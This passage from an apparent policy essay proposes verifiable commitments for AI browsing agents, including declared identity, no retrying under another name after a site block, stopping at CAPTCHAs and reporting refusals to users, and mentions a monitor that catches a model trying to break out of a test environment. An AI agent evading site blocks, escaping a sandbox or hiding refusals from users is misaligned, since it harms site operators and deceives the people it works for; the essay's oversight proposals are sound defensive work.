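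Developers can also act without waiting for the answer. They can give an agent credit for honestly reporting that a site refused it, leave blocked sites out of training, or monitor the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. A similar monitor could look for an agent trying another route after a website has refused it.

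### What a checkable commitment would contain

Site operators can test a promise about what arrives at their servers much more easily than a promise that an agent will be honest. In the directory entry for its own crawler, Cloudflare says the crawler identifies itself as a bot by default, honours robots.txt and "cannot bypass CAPTCHAs or bot protection". The entry also links to the keys for checking the crawler's signature. "Cannot" is stronger than the "will not" in Anthropic's rules because it describes how Cloudflare built the software, and anyone with a website can check whether it is true.

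A commitment for browsing agents would need to cover more, since they log in, fill in forms and share a browser with a person.

| Part of the commitment | What the developer would promise | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Products | The rules cover every agent, including local browsers and extensions | Compare the list with what the company sells |
| Identity | The agent's name is in each request it makes while in control | Send the agent to a test site and read the log |
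| Refusals | After a block, no retry under another name, address or supplier | Block the declared name on a new, unlisted site |
| CAPTCHAs | The agent stops or hands over to the user | Put a CAPTCHA on the test site |
| Reports to users | The agent says when a site has refused it | Compare its report with the site's log |
| Changes | Dated versions, with notice before a rule becomes weaker | Compare archived copies |

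The rule on identity should apply to the service that a site would want to judge. In Lee's example, Cloudflare's tool for scanning web addresses runs on the company's general cloud browser but has its own signature, so a site can admit the scanner without admitting every customer who rents a browser. The rule need not reveal the user's identity, because "claude-agent" names a product that many people use.

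Anthropic and OpenAI already meet part of the rule on changes. Anthropic lets readers sign up for notice of substantial changes to its crawler rules, and OpenAI's page offers a feed of updates. A site operator using either would learn of an edit like OpenAI's in December 2025, but only after it took effect.

OpenAI could put such a commitment in its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec also contains public commitments beyond the model's measurable behaviour, including limits on how OpenAI deploys its models. Anthropic could apply its rules for crawlers and hosted browsers to its browser extension.

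Test sites like Cloudflare's and tagged page addresses like those of Chen and colleagues can expose a disguised visit, but neither can establish that a developer kept a page out of training or didn't buy the same text from a supplier that had copied it earlier. An outside auditor would need access to the developer's records and contracts to verify those promises.
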